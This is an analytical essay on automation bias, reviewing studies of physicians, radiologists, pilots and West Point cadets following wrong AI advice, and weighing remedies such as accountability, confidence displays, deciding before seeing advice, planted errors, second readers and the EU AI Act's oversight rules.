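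The trial shows that physicians can remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the training helped. The course halved the effect if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points instead of the 14 lost here, and achieved nothing if they would also have lost 14. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give the course to a random half of the physicians, give flawed advice to a random half of each group, and compare the two groups' losses.

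Such a trial would also need physicians working without AI. Otherwise, a course could look harmful because it taught people to make better use of good advice. If it raised scores with sound advice from 75% to 85% and left scores with flawed advice at 70%, the gap would grow from 5 points to 15, although neither score had fallen.

In a trial that Sánchez describes, access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' diagnostic scores (76% with it, 74% without). But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites newer evidence that physicians may gain more from such models after structured AI-literacy training. Some of the 14 points in Qazi's trial may therefore come from help that the physicians with flawed advice missed, rather than from harm the advice did.

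In the AutoCAMS experiments, people checked more after they had experienced a wrong diagnosis than after a warning alone. The Pakistani course taught physicians critical evaluation for 20 hours, but nothing in its published outline suggests that it let them accept a wrong answer and then discover the mistake, so the trial is not a test of exposure training.

A lecture alone does not seem to be enough for beginners. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard an introduction to AI's capabilities and limits and then worked on diagnoses with a chatbot. They still did not reliably recognize when its influence was helpful and when it was harmful. This was a pilot exercise, and the students may have known too little medicine to judge the chatbot's answers.

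### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A physician and an AI system can give the same wrong diagnosis because the case is difficult, even if the physician didn't follow the system. Commission errors therefore have no direct baseline, but Cusacovich and colleagues found a way to estimate one.

Thirteen Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses while the physician talked to the patient. In the rest, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the physician never saw them. The researchers could then count how often physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

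When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, an experimenter might have reported an automation-bias rate of 56%, but more than two-thirds of those errors would probably have occurred without the assistant. Even the 17-point difference could be due to chance, since the adjusted odds ratio of 2.08 had a confidence interval from 0.89 (slightly less agreement when the suggestion was visible) to 5.19 (much more).

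The hidden agreement was so common partly because the researchers had selected difficult cases. The assistant also received only what the patient told the physician, so both could err if the physician forgot to ask a question. Overall, the assistant helped physicians, who included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the paper's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

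### Does clinical training protect people?

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten radiology residents in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth year. All the advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented cases, assigned a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine annual screening. Every case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

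Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, made a similar comparison with 21 clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training. Each read four children's records and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis.

| | Correct decisions with right advice | Correct decisions with wrong advice |
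|---|---|---|
| Breast imaging, early residents | 58 of 75 (77%) | 34 of 75 (45%) |
| Breast imaging, advanced residents | 68 of 75 (91%) | 67 of 75 (89%) |
| Autism, training not completed | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 |
| Autism, training completed | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

In the breast-imaging study, early and advanced residents' recommendations differed most when the patient had cancer and the AI underestimated the risk. Early residents then recommended the right step in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when the AI's estimate was right. Advanced residents did so in 96% of cases when the estimate was too low and 88% when it was right, so the wrong advice did not measurably worsen their recommendations.

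The autism study's result for wrong advice is in the same direction, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only ten decisions. By an exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 times in 100 if training made no difference. One of the two records with wrong advice also mistakenly included a sentence stating that the child had autism. Only two of six clinicians referred that child when the software suggested otherwise. Three of six did without the software, so the other three missed or ignored the sentence even with no advice to mislead them.

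Unlike these two comparisons, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports each group's accuracy before it saw any advice. In 2021 the researchers asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave their own answer, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

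When the AI's advice was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the advice was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points for students and 14.7 for qualified radiographers. This suggests that the qualified radiographers were better at telling good advice from bad, and not just more suspicious of all advice. But students gave only 53 final answers on examinations that the AI got wrong, and qualified radiographers gave only 39. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone.

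In all the studies, people with more clinical training followed wrong advice less often, but none of the studies assigned training at random. Advanced residents are also older and more confident than beginners, and residents who struggled may have left. Still, early and advanced residents in one specialty are much more alike than radiologists and members of the public, so training is a plausible cause.

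The finding seems to conflict with the evidence on pilots, whose long experience did not protect them from being misled by a false fire message. The two groups probably erred for different reasons. The pilots knew that a message alone did not justify a shutdown, but they did not check it properly. Many early residents may not have known enough to see that the risk estimate was wrong. Even when the AI estimate was right, early residents chose the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers. Clinical training can supply missing knowledge, but it does not ensure that people use what they already know.

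The format of the cases also helped the advanced residents. The breast-imaging cases described the findings in words, so the residents could not miss a finding on an image. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the mammograms themselves, and wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced ones. Leroy and colleagues cite another study, of wound diagnosis, in which certified training and experience as a physician reduced but did not eliminate agreement with wrong AI recommendations.

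Residents chose the correct category despite wrong advice in 93 breast-imaging cases, but in 18 of these they still recommended the step that fitted the AI's estimate. They resemble the AutoCAMS student who followed the aid despite seeing that the readings contradicted it. Asking such residents why their recommendation did not match their own description would help more than another lesson on recognising cancer.

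### Advice about triage

The evidence above concerns diagnosis. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) reports the nearest experiment on triage. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, answered questions about triage, risk and treatment, then reconsidered their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. The researchers scored the answers against clinical guidelines and varied the patient's race and sex to look for bias.

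The task in this experiment resembles a nurse's decision about one patient more than a radiologist's work on a ranked list. The main outcome was accuracy, not the share of wrong advice that physicians accepted. None of the other experiments in clinics or simulations described above had staff work through a list on which software placed some urgent cases near the bottom.

Alberdi's design could fill that gap. Researchers could give one group of radiologists a list sorted by AI and another group the same scans in order of arrival, with the same time to read them. Some urgent scans would be low on the AI's list. Comparing how many of those scans each group missed would measure omission errors against an unaided baseline. Giving half of each group exposure training beforehand would show how much of the difference training removes. Until someone runs such an experiment, conclusions about training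 for AI triage depend on the assumption that people treat a low rank much as they treat an unmarked mammogram.

### West Point cadets and the public

Military AI systems already help commanders identify targets. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used one, the Maven Smart System, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

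Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report the most encouraging evidence that training might work. They tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To make the two groups similar, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

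Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft without time pressure and learned each time whether they were right. In each of the ten trials that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. They were told the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, and it was right or wrong at random. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier trials, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer.

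| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of those with wrong advice (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The first row gives the published rates of automation bias. They look low because the advice was correct in about half of the trials in the denominator, and nobody could wrongly follow correct advice. The second row is more informative: cadets followed about one in 12 wrong recommendations, compared with almost one in five for the public. After adjusting for each person's repeated answers, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100 times.

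Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). This description made almost no difference among young, university-educated members of the public. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible, although in this experiment the description did not affect whether the advice was right.

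Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as algorithm aversion, but many of the "rejections" it counts must come from people who already agreed with the advice. The row therefore cannot support their conclusion that aversion was equally common in both groups. If that conclusion were right, cadets would have avoided bad advice without rejecting more good advice, which is what a training course should achieve. Only about half the advice was right, so a figure of 44% of all trials means that people did not switch in roughly nine out of ten trials with right advice. Even people who guessed would have given the right answer at the start about half the time, and had no reason to switch. A proper measure would include only trials in which the first answer was wrong.

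### What made the cadets different?

Cadets were not randomly assigned to military training. West Point selects its applicants, and the people it admits may have been more careful even before the academy taught them about AI, warfighting and responsible use of technology. The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT and similar tools became widespread in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to follow an AI system's advice may still have changed.

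The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. The public scored 52% on a task with two possible answers, which is about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing can reasonably follow advice from a trained system, and under the justified-checking yardstick this may not be bias. The cadets could do the task fairly well, so they had a better reason to stick with their first answer.

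Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets' advantage remained. But those scores were based on only five aircraft, too few to measure skill well. A person who guesses will get at least four right almost 20% of the time, so the adjustment can account for only part of a difference in skill.

The same analysis gives little evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the public on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, but within each group, people with higher scores followed wrong advice no less often. The index is crude, with only two quiz questions on how AI works, so good teaching might still help. But an army should not expect to reproduce the cadets' result just by adding lectures on machine learning.

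Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the full public survey that found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If that pattern is causal, a very short AI course could make people rely on AI more, and only a longer one would make them more careful.

The experiment measured only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the experiment could not show whether cadets would overlook a threat that an AI system had failed to report. In AutoCAMS, practice with one kind of failure did little to help participants handle the other, so the cadets' good result with wrong advice does not show that they would notice missed threats.

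Everyone in both groups answered before seeing any advice, which probably helped them too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a report on medical AI, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Officers who see the system's recommendation immediately may therefore follow more wrong advice than these cadets did.

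### Do laboratory studies exaggerate the bias?

No mistake in these experiments led to a patient's death or an aircraft being shot down. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue that this lack of real consequences matters a great deal. They compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that were not part of their work.

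The studies in which experts did a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

The comparison is suggestive, but it counts results without adjusting for study size. A small study can easily miss a real bias, and experts are harder to recruit than online workers. The count is also slightly unreliable because the breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten.

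Some of the gap between the survey respondents and the West Point cadets may reflect effort. The respondents scored near 50% in practice, as one would expect if they were not trying very hard. The cadets probably had more reason to try, since they were identifying military aircraft at a military academy. If so, the experiment exaggerates how biased the public is and therefore how much military training helps.

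Lack of expertise can't be the main cause of the errors by clinicians and pilots. The mammogram readers and the physicians in Pakistan were qualified people doing familiar kinds of work, but they still gave many fewer correct answers when the advice was wrong or missing. Professional pilots also made such errors in simulators. That leaves the lack of real consequences as the possible explanation.

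Real consequences should make people more careful at work, but some features of laboratory studies also make people more careful. Participants know they are being tested. They also see far more errors than they would at work. In Qazi's trial, for example, half of the recommendations shown to the group given flawed advice were wrong. Each error that participants catch reminds them to keep checking. Laboratory studies could therefore understate the bias as easily as exaggerate it.

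Trials with real patients can show whether over-reliance on an aid does more harm than the aid does good. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 participants in breast screening to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two people. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which readers had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. If radiologists had relied on the software so heavily that they missed more cancers overall, this rate should have been higher with AI. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%.

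This is good for patients, but good software can help even a biased radiologist find more cancers overall. To show whether these radiologists were biased, the trial would have to report separately how they did on the cancers the software missed.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians copied a chatbot's assessments in real consultations. The chatbot, PreA, assisted with some consultations and not others, and the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the two apart from the physicians' notes. It did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But if PreA's assessments usually resembled what the physicians would have written without it, the notes would look alike however much the physicians relied on it. The test also could not isolate how physicians handled PreA's errors.

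Short experiments may also miss a gradual loss of skill. Sánchez reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI use did cause it, routine use could weaken the protection that clinical training seems to provide. The advanced residents could reject wrong estimates because they could judge the cases themselves, and doctors who use AI every day may gradually lose that ability.

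## Measures that do not depend on the operator's training

If the effects of training fade, or daily use of AI erodes the skills that protect against automation bias, an organisation can still change what operators are accountable for, what the aid shows them and when, and who reviews each case after them. Some of these measures prevent errors, while others only catch them later or show how common they are.

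### Answering for accuracy or for speed

A radiologist who faces few consequences for missing a bleed has little personal reason to check for one. Holding people accountable increases their personal stake. Researchers usually do this by telling them they will have to explain and justify their performance afterwards, which gives them a reason to look for their own mistakes first.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 181 participants to see whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors, but those held accountable for their speed relied on the aid more. Accountability therefore leads people to focus on whatever they expect to be asked about.

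Hospitals often buy triage software to shorten waits, and the easiest result to report each month is the time to a finished reading. A manager who praises radiologists for short times holds them accountable for speed, and on this evidence they will probably rely more on the software, regardless of their training.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment, in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. With about 13 students in each combination of aid and accountability, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, so the result is consistent with the larger experiment but adds little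 evidence.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline pilots accountable, but the pilots did not respond in the same way, perhaps because they already answer to examiners, employers and accident investigators. Accountability probably works best for people who do not already have to justify their decisions, who may include nurses whose accepted triage ratings no one reviews.

Accountability can also encourage people to accept the aid's output. If a hospital requires a written reason only when a nurse overrides the software, accepting the software's rating is quicker and easier to defend. The hospital could remove that advantage by also requiring reasons for a random sample of accepted ratings.

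### Advice that leaves the pilot something to work out

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. In a wing stall the pilot should lower the nose and add power, while in a tail stall the pilot should pull back and reduce the flaps. A pilot who trusts a wrong diagnosis may therefore make the stall worse.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with correct advice and 89% with wrong advice.

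Those figures imply a minimum reliability. If the aid is right in a share q of cases, pilots who use it stall less often overall only if

18q + 89(1 − q) < 30,

which requires q to be above about 83%. An aid that was right four times out of five would make these pilots less safe. The calculation assumes that they would treat advice in the same way whatever its reliability, and with nine pilots in each group the percentages are rough.

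Wrong advice did more harm on the command display than on the status display. A pilot whose status display reads "tail ice" still has to choose the recovery, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft does not feel as it should. In the AutoCAMS experiments, students whose aid only named the fault followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as students whose aid also carried out the repair. This may not contradict the display result, because all the AutoCAMS students started from the same wrong diagnosis and had unlimited time to test it, and each group had only 14 students. Showing less advice probably helps an operator who has other evidence available and would otherwise obey in a hurry, but it won't help one who accepts the diagnosis itself.

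### Showing the aid's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) kept the icing task but changed what pilots knew about the aid's reliability. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The rest also saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current judgement. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse a first response that was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

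This is one of the most promising results for any of these measures because it addresses a problem that training cannot. An operator who knows only that an aid errs once in 1,000 cases may do best to check none of them.

Now let the aid mark 50 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and let those 50 contain 80% of its errors. These numbers are invented, but they show the mechanism:

| Cases | Average number of errors among them | Cost of checking all of them | Loss avoided |
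|---|---|---|---|
| 50 marked uncertain | 0.8 | 25 | 72 |
| 950 not marked | 0.2 | 475 | 18 |

Checking the marked cases is now worthwhile, and catches 72% of all the errors for a twentieth of the effort of checking everything.

Showing operators the aid's confidence does not protect against errors the aid makes confidently, because an operator who learns to check only when the aid is unsure will not check those cases. The display's usefulness therefore depends on how closely the aid's confidence matches its accuracy. A hospital would need to test the confidence scores on its own patients before telling staff to rely on them.

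### Handing the work back for a while

A short period of manual work in the middle of a session helped people where extra practice beforehand had not. This manual work can follow a fixed schedule or depend on how well each person is monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) compared the two methods. Participants did the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks for three half-hour sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people took over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. A control group left the gauges to the automation throughout.

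All the groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both groups that had one detected significantly more than the control group. Since both methods worked, an employer can use a fixed schedule, which doesn't require knowing who is monitoring badly. The experimenters knew which failures each person had missed, but an employer usually doesn't.

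The experiment could follow people for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it does not show how often operators at work would need one. Handing work back to operators also takes away the automation's help. A pilot can fly by hand when the weather is good and little else is happening, but an emergency department that turns off its triage software loses that help for the patients who arrive that day.

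Hospitals can schedule days without the software's alerts, as the LungIMPACT trial showed. If a hospital also hid the software's marks on those days, its radiologists would get regular practice at reading images unaided. Comparing what they missed on days with and without the software's help would also give the hospital a baseline for unaided reading, which almost no hospital has.

Carmakers use a harsher form of the same measure. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that added more prominent alerts and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. Suspension is harder to ignore. But the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the update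 in April 2024, and the update's effect was still unclear when Kahn and colleagues wrote that November.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who sees an aid's answer first may look only for evidence that fits it. Designers can prevent this by hiding the answer until the operator has recorded their own. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they force operators to think about the case before they can accept the advice.

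The best-known positive result comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which compared three forcing designs with ordinary displays of an AI's recommendation and explanation in an experiment with 199 people. One of the forcing designs required people to decide first. The forcing designs significantly reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was also greater among people who enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital might therefore find that staff dislike the measure and that it helps least with staff who don't enjoy effortful thinking, even though they need it most.

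A trial with doctors had a less encouraging result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

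Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The spread of the scores implies a confidence interval for that gap from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. Deciding first is therefore very unlikely to have helped much, though it may not have reduced accuracy.

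The physicians who decided first often judged correctly from listening, then changed their answers to agree with the faulty machine. Their unaided accuracy did not decline over the four blocks, and from the second block onwards it was higher than the accuracy of their final answers.

What they knew about the AI makes this less foolish than it sounds. Take a physician who is right about 75% of the time, an assumed figure, and who believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, there are two ways to disagree:

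- the AI is right and the physician wrong: 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of cases;
- the AI is wrong and the physician right: 0.04 × 0.75 = 3% of cases.

If the AI is right 96% of the time, it is right in eight out of nine disagreements, and the physician should usually give way. The mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure. Based on that figure, this physician should expect to disagree with the AI on about three recordings in ten, but would disagree on seven or eight in ten in the last block, when the AI was always wrong. When asked afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own judgement fell before their trust in the AI did.

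Eighteen of the trial's participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, the AI deteriorated much faster than a real product is likely to, and everyone completed the blocks in the same order. None of these limits explains why deciding first failed to help, and neither experience nor self-rated skill at listening to hearts changed the result.

The results may differ from those of the earlier experiment because of how clear the evidence was. Answering first protects people if they can later see that they were right. Heart sounds are hard to interpret, and replaying one may leave a doubtful physician as doubtful as before. The West Point cadets, who also answered first, could see the aircraft well enough in the easier trials to defend their answer. Deciding first, like checking, therefore seems to need evidence that settles the question.

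Even where the procedure does not help the individual, a hospital can store everyone's first answers and count how often they disagree with the AI. If the rate of disagreement doubles in a week, something has changed in the software, the patients or the staff. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect such shifts. Operators' first answers are much more useful for this than final answers that the AI has already influenced.

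### Planting known errors

An employer can plant errors in an aid's output to measure how many get past its operators. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. As soon as the screener has judged the bag, a message shows that the weapon was a test and whether the screener caught it. The airport also gets a detection rate.

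Such records can reveal problems that no accident report would. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used them to study screeners at a working airport and found that detection declined over the course of a shift when bags arrived quickly. Managers can respond by shortening shifts at busy times, which does not require screeners to become more vigilant.

A planted case measures automation bias only if the aid gets it wrong. A hospital could take an old scan with a bleed that its software missed, give it a fictional name and put it among the unflagged scans. Because real misses are rare, this is the quickest way to measure how well reviewers catch them. In the invented emergency department described earlier, the software leaves five urgent patients per 1,000 in the low-priority pile, so 50 planted cases give reviewers as many misses to catch as 10,000 real patients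 would.

Planted cases also make errors less rare, which in itself makes them easier to find, and they supply the failures that people need to notice to keep checking after exposure training. But they have to look real. If planted scans come from an older machine, staff will learn to recognise the machine. Someone also has to remove each planted case before it takes a bed or a surgeon's time. Planted cases can't be used for work that requires a patient to be present, such as a nurse's examination, and a hospital can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

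Small samples limit what the score can show about one person. A radiologist who catches 40 of 50 planted bleeds could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A sample of this size is enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank colleagues.

### Audits and second readers

Random audits can find kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant. An auditor re-examines a sample of the cases that both the aid and the operator passed, without seeing either result. These errors are rare, so a small audit can easily miss them. In the same invented department, a biased reviewer overlooks 2.75 of the 860 patients in the low-priority pile, or about one in 310. An audit of 100 of those patients would find no errors almost three-quarters of the time, and a manager might mistake that for evidence that no patients were overlooked.

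A second reader examines every case instead of a sample. The benefit depends on the two readers making different mistakes, which is why a second crew member gave little protection in the experiments on briefings. The table compares the measures in the invented department. It assumes that auditors and second readers who do not see the software's rating catch 90% of the urgent patients they examine.

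| Measure | Extra cases reviewed per 1,000 patients | Overlooked urgent patients caught, out of 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten planted cases | 10 | 0, but the reviewer gets ten tests |
| Random audit of a tenth of the low-priority pile | 86 | 0.25 |
| Second reviewer who makes the same mistakes | 860 | 0 |
| Second reviewer who does not see the rating | 860 | 2.5 |

The last row is optimistic, because an urgent case that one person overlooks is often hard for anyone to see. In breast screening, the benefit in practice is much smaller. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled trials of second reading in mammography. When two people read each mammogram and a further step settled their disagreements, the odds of detecting a cancer rose by 2% to 15%, while the odds of recalling a woman for more tests fell by 4% to 8%. Adding computer-aided detection to a single reader did not significantly raise detection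 but led to more recalls.

That is a modest gain in cancers for twice the reading, but this kind of second reading reduces both kinds of error at once.

Changing the order in which the second reader works does not seem to improve cancer detection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested this in English breast screening with nearly 1.2 million women. In half of the batches, the second reader examined the mammograms in reverse order, so that if both readers tired towards the end, they would be tired for different women. Detection was practically the same in both halves of the trial. Either the readers' attention did not decline much within a batch, or declining attention was not the reason they missed cancers.

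In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two people read the mammograms with the highest scores and one person read the rest, which cut the number of readings by about 44%. The trial's results were good overall, but this arrangement removes the second reader from the low-scoring cases, where the software may have missed a cancer. A clinic that adopts it could use a little of the saved time for blind second readings of a random sample of those cases.

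### Two missile systems and two sets of rules

An organisation's rules also determine how much an operator's judgement counts. Kahn and colleagues compare two air-defence systems with very similar functions, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Each has one mode in which the system identifies threatening targets and a person orders the engagement, and another in which it fires on its own unless a person stops it.

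The services used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training consisted of rote drills rather than practice in judgement. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track, which they could do by hand even with the automatic functions on. It also warned sailors in its training material that parts of the system were likely to fail.

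During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. A Defense Science Board review faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Researchers described a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and an operator approved firing on a misidentified target. Requiring a person to approve every shot gives little protection if that person always approves.

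The Navy's approach failed in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew did not take this in and reported a descending military one. Some AutoCAMS students similarly misread the nitrogen flow, though in their case the machine was wrong.

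These incidents cannot show which approach is safer. They happened 15 years apart, to different services facing different threats, and nobody has published the ratio of correct to wrong decisions made by each system's operators. They do suggest that operators should not rely on a system equally for all its jobs. Waiting for human judgement may be fatal when a ballistic missile is approaching. Operators usually have more time to identify aircraft, and because Iraq's air force hardly flew in 2003, almost any aircraft that Patriot labelled hostile was likely to be friendly. The Army could have kept the automatic mode for missiles and required independent identification of aircraft, a rule that would have applied to every crew, however well trained.

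An operator who doubts the equipment still needs another source of information, and time to use it, to avoid a wrong shot. Navy ships and aircraft identify each other partly by an automatic radio query. A 1991 Navy manual warned that this equipment might be malfunctioning, but told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they did not receive the correct response.

### What the rules ask of overseers

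The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, policing, employment and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must be supplied to users in a form that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Those overseeing it must also be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

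These rules are not in force yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date was 2 August 2026 until an amending regulation took effect in July 2026, the National Law Review reports. Under draft guidelines described in Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), emergency triage tools that count as medical devices would have to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law.

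Awareness is a low standard, since Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible, and explaining the bias did not measurably reduce their omission errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds the objection that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, who develops the system, while the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it, where workload, incentives and working practices help to cause it. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but Article 14 does not require it to show that they catch errors.

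Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities could enforce the duty, because proving that automation bias occurred means knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. That is often impossible for a single decision but much easier for a whole department, where planted errors and comparisons with unaided readers can measure the bias. They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on the bias. Such standards could ask users to run these tests.

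In one case the Act requires more than awareness. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, at least two competent people must have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second person helps little when each relies on the other. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are the fields in which a false match can do the most harm.

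Military users have a looser commitment under the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in February 2023 and which is not legally binding. It calls for training to give people who use these systems, or approve their use, enough understanding to make sound judgements. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, say that understanding a system's capabilities and limits will itself reduce the risk of automation bias. The evidence for that is thin. Among the West Point cadets, those who knew more about AI followed wrong advice no less often than the others.

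Under another paragraph of the Declaration, states should "minimize" unintended bias in the AI systems themselves. Steene, who helped develop the text, and Jenks write that it avoids the word "eliminate" because nobody could meet that standard. For automation bias, the Declaration uses the word "mitigate" and sets no acceptable level of remaining risk.
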